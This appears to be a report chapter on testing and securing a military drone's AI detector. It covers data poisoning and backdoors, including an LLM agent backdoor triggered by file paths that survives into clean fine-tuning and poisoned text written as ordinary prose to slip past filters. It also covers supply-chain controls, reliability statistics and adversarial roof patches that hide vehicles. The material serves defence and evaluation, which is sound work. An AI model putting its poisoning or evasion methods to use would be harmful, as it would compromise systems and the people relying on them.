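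When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the largest agent ran the script at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. On ordinary benchmarks before the clean training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

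The backdoor hardly showed in the raw model, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and appeared only after the first round of clean training. A buyer adapting a downloaded model could therefore test it, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by training the model on its own clean data. The most effective poisoned documents stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, so a filter has no conspicuous format to detect.

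The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every attack. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. Hu and colleagues still had some success with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, but far less than 92.7%. Their result does not show how many tokens a different behaviour or model would require. Clean training can also remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then worked over 90% of the time, but later training on clean preferences deactivated it. Perhaps this worked because the later training practised the same behaviour that the backdoor had disabled. A programme that doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't rely on clean training to have the same effect.

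According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned web text reaches a training set only if a website accepts it, a crawler saves it and the developer's filters keep it. The attacker has little direct control over these steps. But the filters mostly check surface quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that text from published poisoning attacks passes reproduced versions of such filters about as often as clean text does. One set of filters kept 93.6% of the program code from a project that supplies faulty code to crawlers. Checking a document's source is therefore more useful than checking how well it reads.

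### From the laboratory to military data

An army's image collection is small and private, and outsiders can't post to it. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, examined a case closer to the drone. They assembled 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small patch into some of the training images, relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks and fine-tuned two common detectors. The table gives the results for the newer detector, YOLOv10, across nine patch sizes. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 100.

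| Share of training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9 | – |
| 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5–10% |
| 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17–39% |
| 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37–50% |

The attack had a high success rate only when it also visibly degraded the detector. At 40%, any sensible acceptance test would reject the detector. The detectors also mistook objects for trucks about as often in clean images as in patched ones, so some of the counted successes probably had nothing to do with the patch. At the same 30% share, the original version of the attack reached 48.5% and 75.7% on two large civilian datasets.

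This is somewhat reassuring, but the percentages partly reflect how small the dataset was. Thirty per cent of 1,456 images is about 440, which is not many for an insider to alter. Liezenga and colleagues tried one kind of attack and say that judging the risk will take larger and more representative military datasets. The pretrained models they started from were presumably clean, but an army that downloads one can't assume it is clean.

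The National Academies found in 2023 that much research assumes the attacker has unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary protections should prevent, and that benchmark datasets can't simulate operational attacks. Laboratory success rates therefore don't reliably estimate how often a backdoor would work in the field, but they are good evidence that a model with a high accuracy score can still contain one.

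The TNO team also built a scanner for poisoned images using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network tends to rebuild unusual patches badly, so the scanner flags images with large errors. On the military images, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one about 94% of the time. Half the test images were poisoned, but a real collection would contain far fewer. If 50 of the 10,000 winter images were poisoned, a scanner that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce 45 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. A person could check those in a day, so the scan would be worth doing. It would probably miss a trigger that looks natural, such as a tarpaulin, and it could not detect a deleted label if the image itself was unchanged.

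### Models and software from outside

Few programmes can afford to train a large model from scratch, so the drone's developer starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Its publisher may have trained it on poisoned data, or someone may have replaced the file on the download site. Some model formats can also contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. The developer should record the model's source and version, check that the file's fingerprint matches the publisher's, and first open the file on an isolated machine. The Department of Defense wants the model's source, training background and scan results in the system's security authorisation package. These steps would not reveal a backdoor already in the model when the publisher computed the fingerprint.

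The software libraries around the model need a bill of materials, a list of every component and its version. If a flaw in an image-reading library becomes public, the programme can search the list and find every affected drone within minutes. The list can't be used to find flaws that nobody has reported. An ordinary software bill of materials may also leave out datasets and base models, so the programme should add them. It can then find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned.

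Code review covers the code that the team and its suppliers have written. The Department of Defense suggests static analysis, in which tools examine code without running it. A review could find a line that sends images to an outside server, or one that drops labels when the program loads them. The review produces a report of findings and fixes. It can't find a backdoor in the model's parameters, because they aren't code. The department's guide also lists notification agreements with suppliers. These help because a supplier may learn of a break-in months before its customers could detect it, but they depend on the supplier noticing the break-in and reporting it honestly.

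### The training environment

The Department of Defense says an attacker inside the training environment could add data, change existing data or labels, or alter the learning process. A wrong setting can do similar damage by accident. The department wants models trained in an authorised environment with limited accounts, records of who did what, and monitoring to confirm that the correct data is used. Its list of controls includes dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a change.

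It also mentions disconnecting the training environment from other networks or giving it a separate segment, although its stated reason is to avoid disrupting high-performance computers. The National Academies argue that separating training and test data from operational networks makes it harder for an intruder on one to reach the other. But separation also slows the use of new images from the field, and it doesn't stop poisoned images that arrive through the approved route.

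For each training run, the developer should save the fingerprints of the data and code, the library versions and the settings so that another team can repeat the run. The two models may differ slightly because of rounding in parallel computation, but their performance should be close, and a large difference would suggest an error in the record. The record can also help explain an unexpected drop in performance between versions, such as a fall in recall from 95% to 91%. Repeating the run can't expose poisoned data, since both teams would train on the same images.

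Developers often package a model, its libraries and its settings in a container, which runs the same way on different computers. The Department of Defense points out that containers let a programme roll back to an earlier version. This is very useful after a bad update but less useful against data poisoning. If altered training images arrived in March, the April, May and June versions may all have the backdoor, and only the provenance records can show that February's is the last safe one. The February version may also contain a software flaw that the programme has since repaired.

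### Storing and signing the model

The finished model file goes into a repository, where an attacker might copy or replace it. Encryption and narrow access rights reduce both risks. Access logs show who opened the file, which may help investigators identify an authorised engineer who copied it, but only after the copy has been made. The Department of Defense wants other missions to be able to find and adapt models in the repository. This reuse saves work but can spread one backdoor to many systems, so the bill of materials should follow each model.

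Before deployment, the programme signs the file using software that computes the fingerprint and produces a signature from it with a secret key. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before loading the model, the drone's software computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If even one parameter has changed, the check fails and the software can refuse to load the file.

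The signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was sound. If the detector learned its backdoor during training, the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid if an attacker signed the file with a stolen key or an engineer signed the wrong version. The signer should therefore compare the file's fingerprint with the one in the test report, ideally with a second person present. The signature should also cover the settings around the model, because raising the score required to display a mark from 0.5 to 0.99 could leave the screen almost blank without changing any of the model's parameters.

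### Rights to data, logs and retraining

Many of these checks depend on material that a contractor holds. The army needs a right to inspect the training data to look for poisoned images or find out whether the data includes images of snow. Without the logs, it may not be able to tell whether a loose connector or an enemy's net caused a failure. If the army has no right to have another company retrain the model, it has to wait for the original contractor and pay the price it sets.

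Missing contract terms have already caused problems for US agencies. GAO reports that FEMA officials could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with federal and state partners because the agency had not secured the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. In another FEMA purchase, officials used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Officials of Maven, a military programme that uses computer vision, said their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They later held a two-day meeting on data rights with legal, programme and contracting staff and wrote more specific terms into new contracts.

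Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 generally requires agencies to include contract terms on data ownership and intellectual property. Under the guidance, independent evaluations should also use data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles what the system will encounter in service. A weapons programme would do well to evaluate systems this way whether or not the guidance binds it, because a vendor who has seen the test images can train on them, deliberately or by mistake.

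Rights and licences can be expensive. Army officials told GAO that proposals for AI targeting software on the XM-30 combat vehicle included fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, which the Army rejected. Some officials on more established programmes think the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. This seems right for the drone, because better models will appear within a year or two, but nobody else will have 10,000 labelled images of the relevant vehicles in the relevant snow conditions. The contract could require the labelling company to deliver the images, labels and provenance records in a format that another developer can use, and to report any break-in within a few days. The army should agree these terms before the award, while other companies are still competing for the work.

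## Measuring reliability before fielding

The drone programme now has a written requirement and a signed model file, and must test whether the model meets the requirement. Test flights are expensive, so testers will want to know how few are enough. The National Academies observe that end-users decide this as much as developers and testers do, and that users will compare the new system with whatever they had before. An analyst who used to search the video by eye may accept less evidence than an artillery officer who will fire on what the model marks. Once the users have chosen a reliability and a confidence level, a short calculation gives the minimum number of trials.

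### The zero-failure rule

Let one trial be a listed vehicle coming into view under the stated conditions, and count it as a success if the detector marks the vehicle in time. If the detector succeeds with probability *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A poor detector can pass by luck. The testers therefore choose *n* so that a detector with reliability *R* would pass only a fraction 1 − *C* of the time, where *C* is the confidence they want:

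*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

To demonstrate 95% reliability at 90% confidence, the detector must find 45 vehicles without a miss, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.95) is 44.9. At the same confidence, it must find 230 to demonstrate 99% reliability and 2,302 to demonstrate 99.9%. Cutting the tolerable miss rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

The 90% confidence level means that a detector that finds 95% of vehicles or fewer would fail this test at least nine times in ten. The chance that a passing detector finds more than 95% may be higher or lower than 90%, because it also depends on how good detectors of this kind usually are. A detector that finds exactly 95% of vehicles has a 10% chance of passing on one attempt but a 41% chance of passing at least once if the contractor can try five times, so the test report should list every attempt.

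Good detectors also often fail under this rule. One that finds 99% of vehicles will miss at least one of 45, and so fail, about 36% of the time. To be 90% sure of passing, a contractor needs a detector that finds 99.8%. The testers can pass more good detectors without lowering their confidence by allowing one miss in 77 trials, or two in 105. The 99% detector passes the 77-trial version 82% of the time instead of 64%, but the test takes 32 more trials. The testers have to choose the version before the test starts, because extending a 45-trial test to 77 after seeing a miss makes a poor detector more likely to pass.

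All of these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent those in service, and the system stays the same during and after the test. Each of these assumptions can easily fail when the system is a detector.

### Repeated looks at the same truck

A drone that films a truck for many seconds can produce hundreds of images in one flight, but each image should not count as a separate trial. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that most current models don't learn in the field and that a trained neural network computes its output in a fixed way. The randomness comes from the inputs, such as sensor noise and weather. Showing the detector the same image 45 times is therefore one trial. Images taken a second apart are only slightly better, because the truck, the light and the snow on the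 ground are nearly the same in all of them. Language-model agents, which can act differently from one run to the next, need other methods.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if one look tells nothing about the next and 1 if every look in a flight gives the same result. If a single look has variance σ², the average of *m* looks from one flight has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Independent looks would give σ²/*m*. The correlation therefore shrinks the evidence by the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, and *n* looks are worth only

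*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Suppose 15 flights give 30 looks each, 450 in all, and the detector never misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the 450 looks count as 450/9.7, or about 46. The table shows how much the claim depends on the correlation, at 90% confidence. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate when combined with the zero-failure rule.

| Correlation between looks | Equivalent independent looks | Reliability supported |
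|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 115 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 46 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 24 | 91% |
| 1 | 15 | 86% |

Filming for longer on each flight barely helps. With a correlation of 0.3 between looks from the same flight, even an unlimited number of looks from 15 flights would be equivalent to no more than 15/0.3, or 50, independent looks. Adding flights does help, and at 30 looks per flight the programme would need 75 flights to support a claim of 99% reliability.

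Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every result is the same. They have to take the figure from earlier trials in which the detector missed some vehicles, or count each flight as one trial and accept the last row of the table. Flights can also be correlated with each other. Fifteen flights in one week over the same three trucks in the same valley are arguably closer to three trials than to 15.

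### When the conditions change

The best-known military example of unrepresentative data is an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a 2021 account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The developers first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. They then switched to a second sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its answers, not an earlier test score.

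This is good evidence that a detector can fail badly outside its training conditions, but weak evidence about how often or why. General Simpson gave the figure from memory, and the report doesn't give the number of images or define "accurate". The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the failure. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which is a broader claim than Simpson made. He blamed the training data, but the remedy he implied is hard for armed forces to follow because they often have plenty of imagery from one viewpoint and hardly any from others, and they can't photograph an enemy's missiles from every angle.

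Figures for the Maven computer-vision programme show a similar fall. According to Military Times, which cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures are at least two years old, and the models have probably improved since. A single overall score would not have shown the fall, and neither would a test held only on clear days.

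### Reliability growth

Engineers rarely leave a system unchanged during development. They test it, find a fault, fix the fault and test again. If the fixes work, failures become rarer, and the failures from the first month describe a system that no longer exists. The Crow-AMSAA model, named partly after the US Army analysis office that developed it, uses all the data anyway by fitting a curve to the total number of failures. In the form given in *Reliability Growth Analysis*, with *a* and *b* as the two constants, the expected number of failures by test hour *t* is

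*N*(*t*) = *at*ᵇ

If *b* is less than 1, failures are becoming less frequent. If it equals 1, they arrive at a constant rate, and if it is more than 1, they are becoming more frequent. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, *abt*ᵇ⁻¹, which matches the formula in JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026). The current mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by that rate.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6 for the drone's hardware. After 1,000 test hours, the model predicts 0.5 × 1,000^0.6, or about 32 failures. The failure rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000^(−0.4), or 0.0189 per hour, so the current MTBF is about 53 hours. Dividing 1,000 hours by the number of failures gives a little under 32 hours, which understates the current MTBF because it counts failures from faults that the engineers have since fixed.

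| Test hours | Expected failures so far | Current MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 | 53 hours |
| 4,930 | 82 | 100 hours |

A manager can use the curve to estimate how much testing a target will require. Raising the MTBF from 53 to 100 hours would take almost 4,000 more test hours, with about 50 more failures to find and fix. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 32 failures, so the 53-hour figure could easily be off by a quarter. The US Department of Defense's handbook on the subject, *MIL-HDBK-189C*, also warns against applying its methods to a programme without tailoring them.

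The curve relies on each fix removing one cause of failure and leaving the rest of the system alone. This is roughly true of tightening a loose connector, which doesn't make the radio overheat, but retraining a model can change every parameter. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 recorded vehicles, and the developer retrains it on images like those 50. The new version misses 40, but 20 of those are vehicles that the old version found. A team that rechecked only the original 50 would see 30 repairs and no harm. If most of the 20 new misses are missile launchers, the army may well prefer the old version.

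The National Academies propose regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after each retraining. The Department of Defense wants these tests to cover worst-case as well as average performance if a system keeps learning in service. It also wants testers to keep the full history of a system's reliability, which would show whether an error fixed in one version has returned in a later one.

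GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* states that the Crow-AMSAA model assumes its pattern of failures within a single test phase. The British SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* likewise has a separate section on breaks in the failure rate. A team that retrains the detector every week and flies 20 hours a week would never collect enough failures to fit a new curve after each retraining. It makes more sense to keep the growth curve for the camera, computer and radio, and to report the detector's misses and false marks separately for each version.

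### Held-out data

The easiest way to test a model is to run it on labelled images that the developers set aside before training. This takes minutes, and testers can repeat it for every version. With a sample of 1,000 independent vehicles, they can measure a 95% detection rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

Test images stop giving a fair measure of reliability once people use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on images of the same 400 vehicles. Each version has a true detection rate of 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The highest-scoring version will still score about 97% by luck, and the developer will deliver that one. The Department of Defense expects the test community to insist on being the approval authority for any data held back for independent tests. Testers can make it harder for developers to tune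 a model to the images by releasing only a pass or fail result and replacing the images from time to time.

Held-out images also have the same gaps as the collection they came from. If every image in the collection shows missiles from an oblique angle, the held-out ones will too, and the model can score well without ever being trained or tested on a view from above. For this reason the Department of Defense separates verification, which checks whether the data are correct and properly labelled, from validation, which checks whether they cover the intended mission.

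Even with representative images, the score may measure the wrong thing. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms can make the detector unusable. Developers can examine this trade-off by training several versions with different penalties and plotting each version's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. The version that looks like the best compromise on the graph may not be the one commanders want. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

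### Designed experiments

The programme can choose the conditions for its test flights, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Three altitudes, four kinds of weather, three types of terrain, two times of day and five vehicle types make 360 combinations. Testing each one 45 times would take 16,200 trials.

A designed experiment yields more information from fewer trials by varying several conditions at once. If testers run half of 200 trials at noon and half at dusk, with the other conditions balanced across both halves, all 200 help compare noon with dusk. The same trials also help compare altitudes and vehicle types. Another design, the covering array, ensures that every pair of conditions, such as snow and a missile launcher, occurs together at least once. For the drone this takes at least 20 trials, and a good design needs few more. A covering array can reveal that a combination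 causes trouble, but one trial per pair provides almost no information about how often it does so.

The saving depends on interpolating between tested points, which is risky for a learned model. For example, a detector that finds 96% of trucks at both 300 and 600 metres might find only half of them at 450 metres, because trucks at that distance appear at an image size that was rare in training. The Department of Defense notes that these designs estimate the error between test points from the variation at the points themselves, so a drop in performance over a narrow range between points would not show up in the statistics.

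A step-by-step search is better at finding such gaps. After a slightly weak result at 500 metres, the testers would fly at 480, then 460, and so on until they found where the problem starts. Existing tools can automate this search, but they are designed for programmes that have an approved simulation to run it in. Inputs chosen by an attacker need a separate search. The department also warns that testers may be unable to reproduce a failure, since they can't recreate the exact image outdoors, so they should save the raw input to the model as well as a note of the weather and altitude.

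The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing for the US defence secretary, covers all weapons and still advocates designed experiments, on the grounds that they extract the most information from limited resources. This advice is compatible with the warnings about machine learning as long as testers use the results to support claims about average performance, not to claim that the detector has no weak spots.

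### Simulation

A simulator can fly the drone over 10,000 snowy valleys in a night. It can also stage situations that would be dangerous or impossible on a test range. The US services built the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter. According to DOT&E, it allowed realistic scenarios with threats packed more densely than testers could manage in open air.

The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time on artificial sensor data. The Department of Defense says that a simulation may miss important failure modes unless it runs the real software on its intended operating system and processors. For example, a detector may mark every truck on a fast laboratory computer but drop frames on the drone's slower one. To build and maintain such a simulation, the government needs rights to the software and people who can update the simulation as the software changes.

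Running more simulated flights reduces only random error. If the artificial snow is too smooth, 10,000 flights might give a detection rate of 97%, with a margin of error of a third of a percentage point, when the true rate in real snow is 80%. People may not notice what is wrong with the artificial snow, because learned models can react to image patterns that mean nothing to a person. Synthetic training images have the same weakness. One check compares real and synthetic images using principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which data vary. A large difference suggests a fault in the synthetic images, but a close match does not prove that they contain everything that matters.

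The stronger check is to repeat some simulated flights for real and compare the results. An older study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed testing thousands of cases in simulation and then flying some of the unusual ones. But live flights cover only a small part of what the simulator covers. If the detector's behaviour can change abruptly, agreement between simulated and live flights in summer and autumn is weak evidence that they will agree in winter. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its methods can't validate a simulation for conditions where it has no live data and behaviour may be highly irregular.

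Validating simulations takes enough resources to hold up programmes. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E approved 87 test plans. It rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy, in both cases because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

### Formal methods

Testing checks only a few inputs, whereas a formal method proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. If each pixel of a one-megapixel grey image can stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3^1,000,000 possible images, which is too many to test.

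A proof can show that no change in brightness within a given range will alter a network's output. Suppose a network gives a vehicle the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and displays a mark if the score is above 0.4. Changes in brightness can move *x*₁ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.5, so no change of this size can remove the mark. Verification tools carry ranges like these through every layer of a network. The ranges tend to widen along the way, so a simple tool may be unable to prove a property that is true. Better tools split the ranges or solve the constraints exactly, which takes far more computing.

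Network size is one limit on formal verification. The Department of Defense cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that language models are orders of magnitude larger. That result dates from 2018, so newer tools may well handle larger networks.

A more basic problem is that a proof requires the property to be stated mathematically. This is easy for "the mark survives a 2% change in brightness" but not for "the detector finds trucks in snow", because nobody can define the set of all images of trucks in snow. Proofs therefore tend to cover small changes to images the programme already has. They are more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that converts coordinates, where engineers can specify the right answer exactly.

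### Calibrated confidence

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each mark. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the marks with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and an analyst can use the scores to decide which marks to check first. In the Air Force experiment the program was right about 25% of the time, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said. This overconfidence is arguably worse than the low accuracy, because anyone relying on the scores would have had no reason to recheck the marks.

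To measure calibration, testers sort the marks into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Suppose 100 marks have an average confidence of 0.9 and 88 are correct, a gap of two points. Another 100 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 45 are correct, a gap of 15 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of marks, is 8.5 points. Developers can often narrow this gap by using a separate set of images to rescale the confidence scores, without retraining the model.

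A detector can be well calibrated without detecting well. About 49% of the drone's marks are correct, so a detector that gave every mark a confidence of 0.49 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the analyst tell correct marks from wrong ones. Calibration is also specific to the conditions in which the testers measured it. Scores adjusted on summer images can be far too high in snow, which is when the analyst most needs a warning. The detector scores only the things it has marked, so a truck it misses gets no low score to alert the analyst.

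### Live trials

Only live trials combine the real camera, radio link, weather and operators, but they are also the scarcest evidence. DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics among the constraints. Little can be learned about reliability from a few trials. For example, FlightGlobal reports that one of three tests of the AARGM-ER succeeded in the 2025 fiscal year. This missile attacks air-defence radars and is not presented as an AI system. At 90% confidence, one success in three is compatible with any true success rate from about 2% to 86%.

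Many live tests also fall short of what their planners intended. In its 2025 report, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes included too little data, unrealistic range conditions, and test systems that differed from the ones units would receive. DOT&E also approved some test plans only with conditions, often because they poorly covered environments such as the arctic.

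The same report gives results for the systems themselves. The earlier figures cover the 2016 to 2024 fiscal years.

| DOT&E's judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Systems did worst on suitability, which covers matters such as reliability, availability, safety and training. Ten of the 13 fell short at least in part. The table covers mixed groups of weapons, so it doesn't measure AI systems in particular, and the yearly changes are less dramatic than they look. If the chance of being judged effective had stayed at 53%, four or fewer successes among 11 systems would still occur about one year in five. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a drop that large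 roughly 6% of the time, but each year's systems are different. The watchdog POGO also reports that DOT&E's staff was cut by more than half.

Another problem in live trials of AI is deciding what counts as a failure. In an Air Force planning experiment in 2025, AI tools proposed courses of action faster than people could, but some of the plans were not viable. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon under cloud. A hurried reviewer could easily approve such a plan. If reviewers notice four out of five flawed plans, 45 approved plans in a row support a reliability of about 94%, not 95%. If they notice only half, the figure falls to 90%. Testers can measure the share of flawed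 plans that reviewers notice by including some with known flaws without telling the reviewers.

The Department of Defense adds that when people and AI work together, testers should check whether decisions were made for valid reasons as well as whether the outcomes were good, because tests cover so few situations. In the drone example, an analyst may report the right truck because the detector marked it correctly or because she happened to notice its tracks in the snow. Only the first case is evidence that the detector works. A recording of what she looked at, and when, can help testers tell which happened.

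With a budget of 40 flights, the drone programme could fly 15 in conditions drawn at random from the operating envelope and count only those towards the 95% claim. It could use the other 25 to test conditions where held-out images or simulation suggested trouble. The two sets of results should stay separate, because the targeted flights will probably produce more misses than normal operations would, and combining the results would make the detector look worse than it is. A contractor who chose 25 easy flights could make it look better than it is.

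## Testing against an attacker

Random test flights measure how well a drone's detector works in its usual conditions, but an enemy can try hundreds of patterns on a similar detector and paint the one that fools it best on every truck. Testers therefore have to search for damaging inputs themselves, using means the enemy could plausibly have, and then measure how much harm those inputs do.

### Random and chosen changes

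A very simple detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and display a mark if the total is above 0.5. If a truck scores 0.9 and sensor noise then shifts every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, each shift changes the score by 0.0001. Most of the shifts cancel out, so the total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01, and the detector still marks the truck.

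An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by the same 0.01, but always in the direction that lowers the score. The effects add up, so the score falls by 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1, and the mark disappears. Each pixel changes no more than it would under random noise, but the total effect is a hundred times larger. A tester could add random noise to a million images and never see a drop that large. Good average performance on noisy images therefore sets no limit on how far an attacker can lower the score.

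Real detectors are not simple sums, but attackers can find damaging changes with the same mathematics that developers use for training, except that they leave the parameters alone and adjust the image to raise the loss. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, express the attacker's problem as

max loss( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ), with *δ* in Δ

Here *x* is the image, *y* is the correct label, *f* is the detector and *δ* is the change. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, which for a truck crew is anything they can do to their own truck. The crew needs one pattern that works from many angles, in sun and in shade. A computer therefore tries the pattern on many images, randomly turning, resizing and brightening it, and adjusts it to improve its average effect. The calculation also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and fine detail that would blur at a distance.

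Wang and colleagues used this method to hide cars from several detectors. One of their datasets has 541 images from a drone moving over a crowded car park. The table shows three detectors' average confidence for the real cars. Detectors of this kind usually display a mark when confidence is above 0.5.

| Pattern on the car roof | Pretrained detector | Retrained on local images | Retrained with a defence |
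|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Optimised against the pretrained detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Optimised with full knowledge of the detector | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

A tester who tried only random patterns on the retrained detector would have seen confidence fall from 0.94 to 0.93 and concluded that roof patterns were harmless. These figures are average confidence scores, not detection rates, so an average of 0.43 can include many cars that still score above 0.5.

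### From the screen to the roof

An adversarial pattern that works on a computer may fail outdoors. Changing conditions can greatly weaken it, according to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) notes that two early studies of aerial imagery never printed their patterns.

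Wang and colleagues optimised patterns against a pretrained detector, printed them, and fixed them to car roofs on a street under a stationary camera. The detector's confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01, and that of a version retrained on 780 images of the street fell from 0.96 to 0.38. The digital version of the attack had reduced their confidence to 0.14 and 0.36 respectively, so printing did little or nothing to weaken it.

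This experiment favoured the attacker because the camera didn't move, the patterns were in full view, and the attacker could use the defender's own training images. It shows that a printed pattern can hide a car from above, but not how often such a pattern would hide a muddy truck from a drone at 500 metres.

### Routes into a finished system

A painted roof is only one form of attack. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the US military research agency DARPA, Bastian (2025) marks eight places where an enemy could interfere with an AI system. Three involve poisoning the data or the model during development. Attacks on a finished drone differ mainly in the access they require.

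A network intruder needs a way into a computer, such as a stolen password, an unpatched software flaw or a few minutes alone with a maintenance laptop. The intruder could then replace the model file, raise the confidence threshold for displaying a mark, or delete marks before they reach the screen. Deleting marks takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides every vehicle in any weather. The National Academies judge that ordinary cyber threats often outweigh those specific to AI.

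To alter the sensor's input, an attacker needs a line of sight or a transmitter within range. A laser can blind the camera. A false satellite-navigation signal leaves the picture intact but makes the drone miscalculate its position, so every mark appears in the wrong place. An attacker who has already broken into the link between the camera and the computer can change individual pixels, as in the example above.

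An attacker needs access only to the vehicles or the ground to use patterns and decoys. A pattern hides a real truck from the detector, although a person watching the video might easily see it. A decoy, such as a plywood truck, leads the detector to mark something worthless and may also fool the analyst.

In an extraction attack, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, either by stealing the file or by sending the model many inputs and training a copy on its outputs. A truck crew can't collect outputs from a drone in flight because they can't see the analyst's screen. But if they recover a crashed drone with unencrypted storage, they can test patterns on the real detector for as long as they like. The National Academies also describe inversion attacks, which use a model's outputs to reconstruct some of its training data. For this detector, an inversion attack might reveal which enemy vehicles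 the army had photographed.

Denial of service makes the system useless but need not change anything in it. A jammer within radio range can cut the link to the screen. The enemy could also lay out 200 plywood shapes, about half of which the detector would mark. The analyst would then get 139 marks in four hours instead of 39, or one every 104 seconds, and only 14% of them would be correct.

### Impractical attacks and cheap decoys

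Many published attacks would be hard to carry out in a war, which is a serious objection to testing against them. The National Academies made this point in 2023 about attacks that need unrestricted access to the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) likewise says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

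Keeping the model secret doesn't remove the threat, because a pattern built on another model may also work against it. In the car-park experiment, a pattern built on the pretrained detector cut the retrained detector's confidence from 0.94 to 0.55. The attacker had an advantage here because the second detector was a retrained version of the first. On the street images, Wang and colleagues tried such a pattern on a much smaller detector of a newer design, and confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. An unusual detector may therefore give some protection, but an army would be unwise to depend on it.

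DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. This is weak reassurance, because it also says that the ability to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses is still limited. DARPA concludes that the risks are largely unknown, which seems fair.

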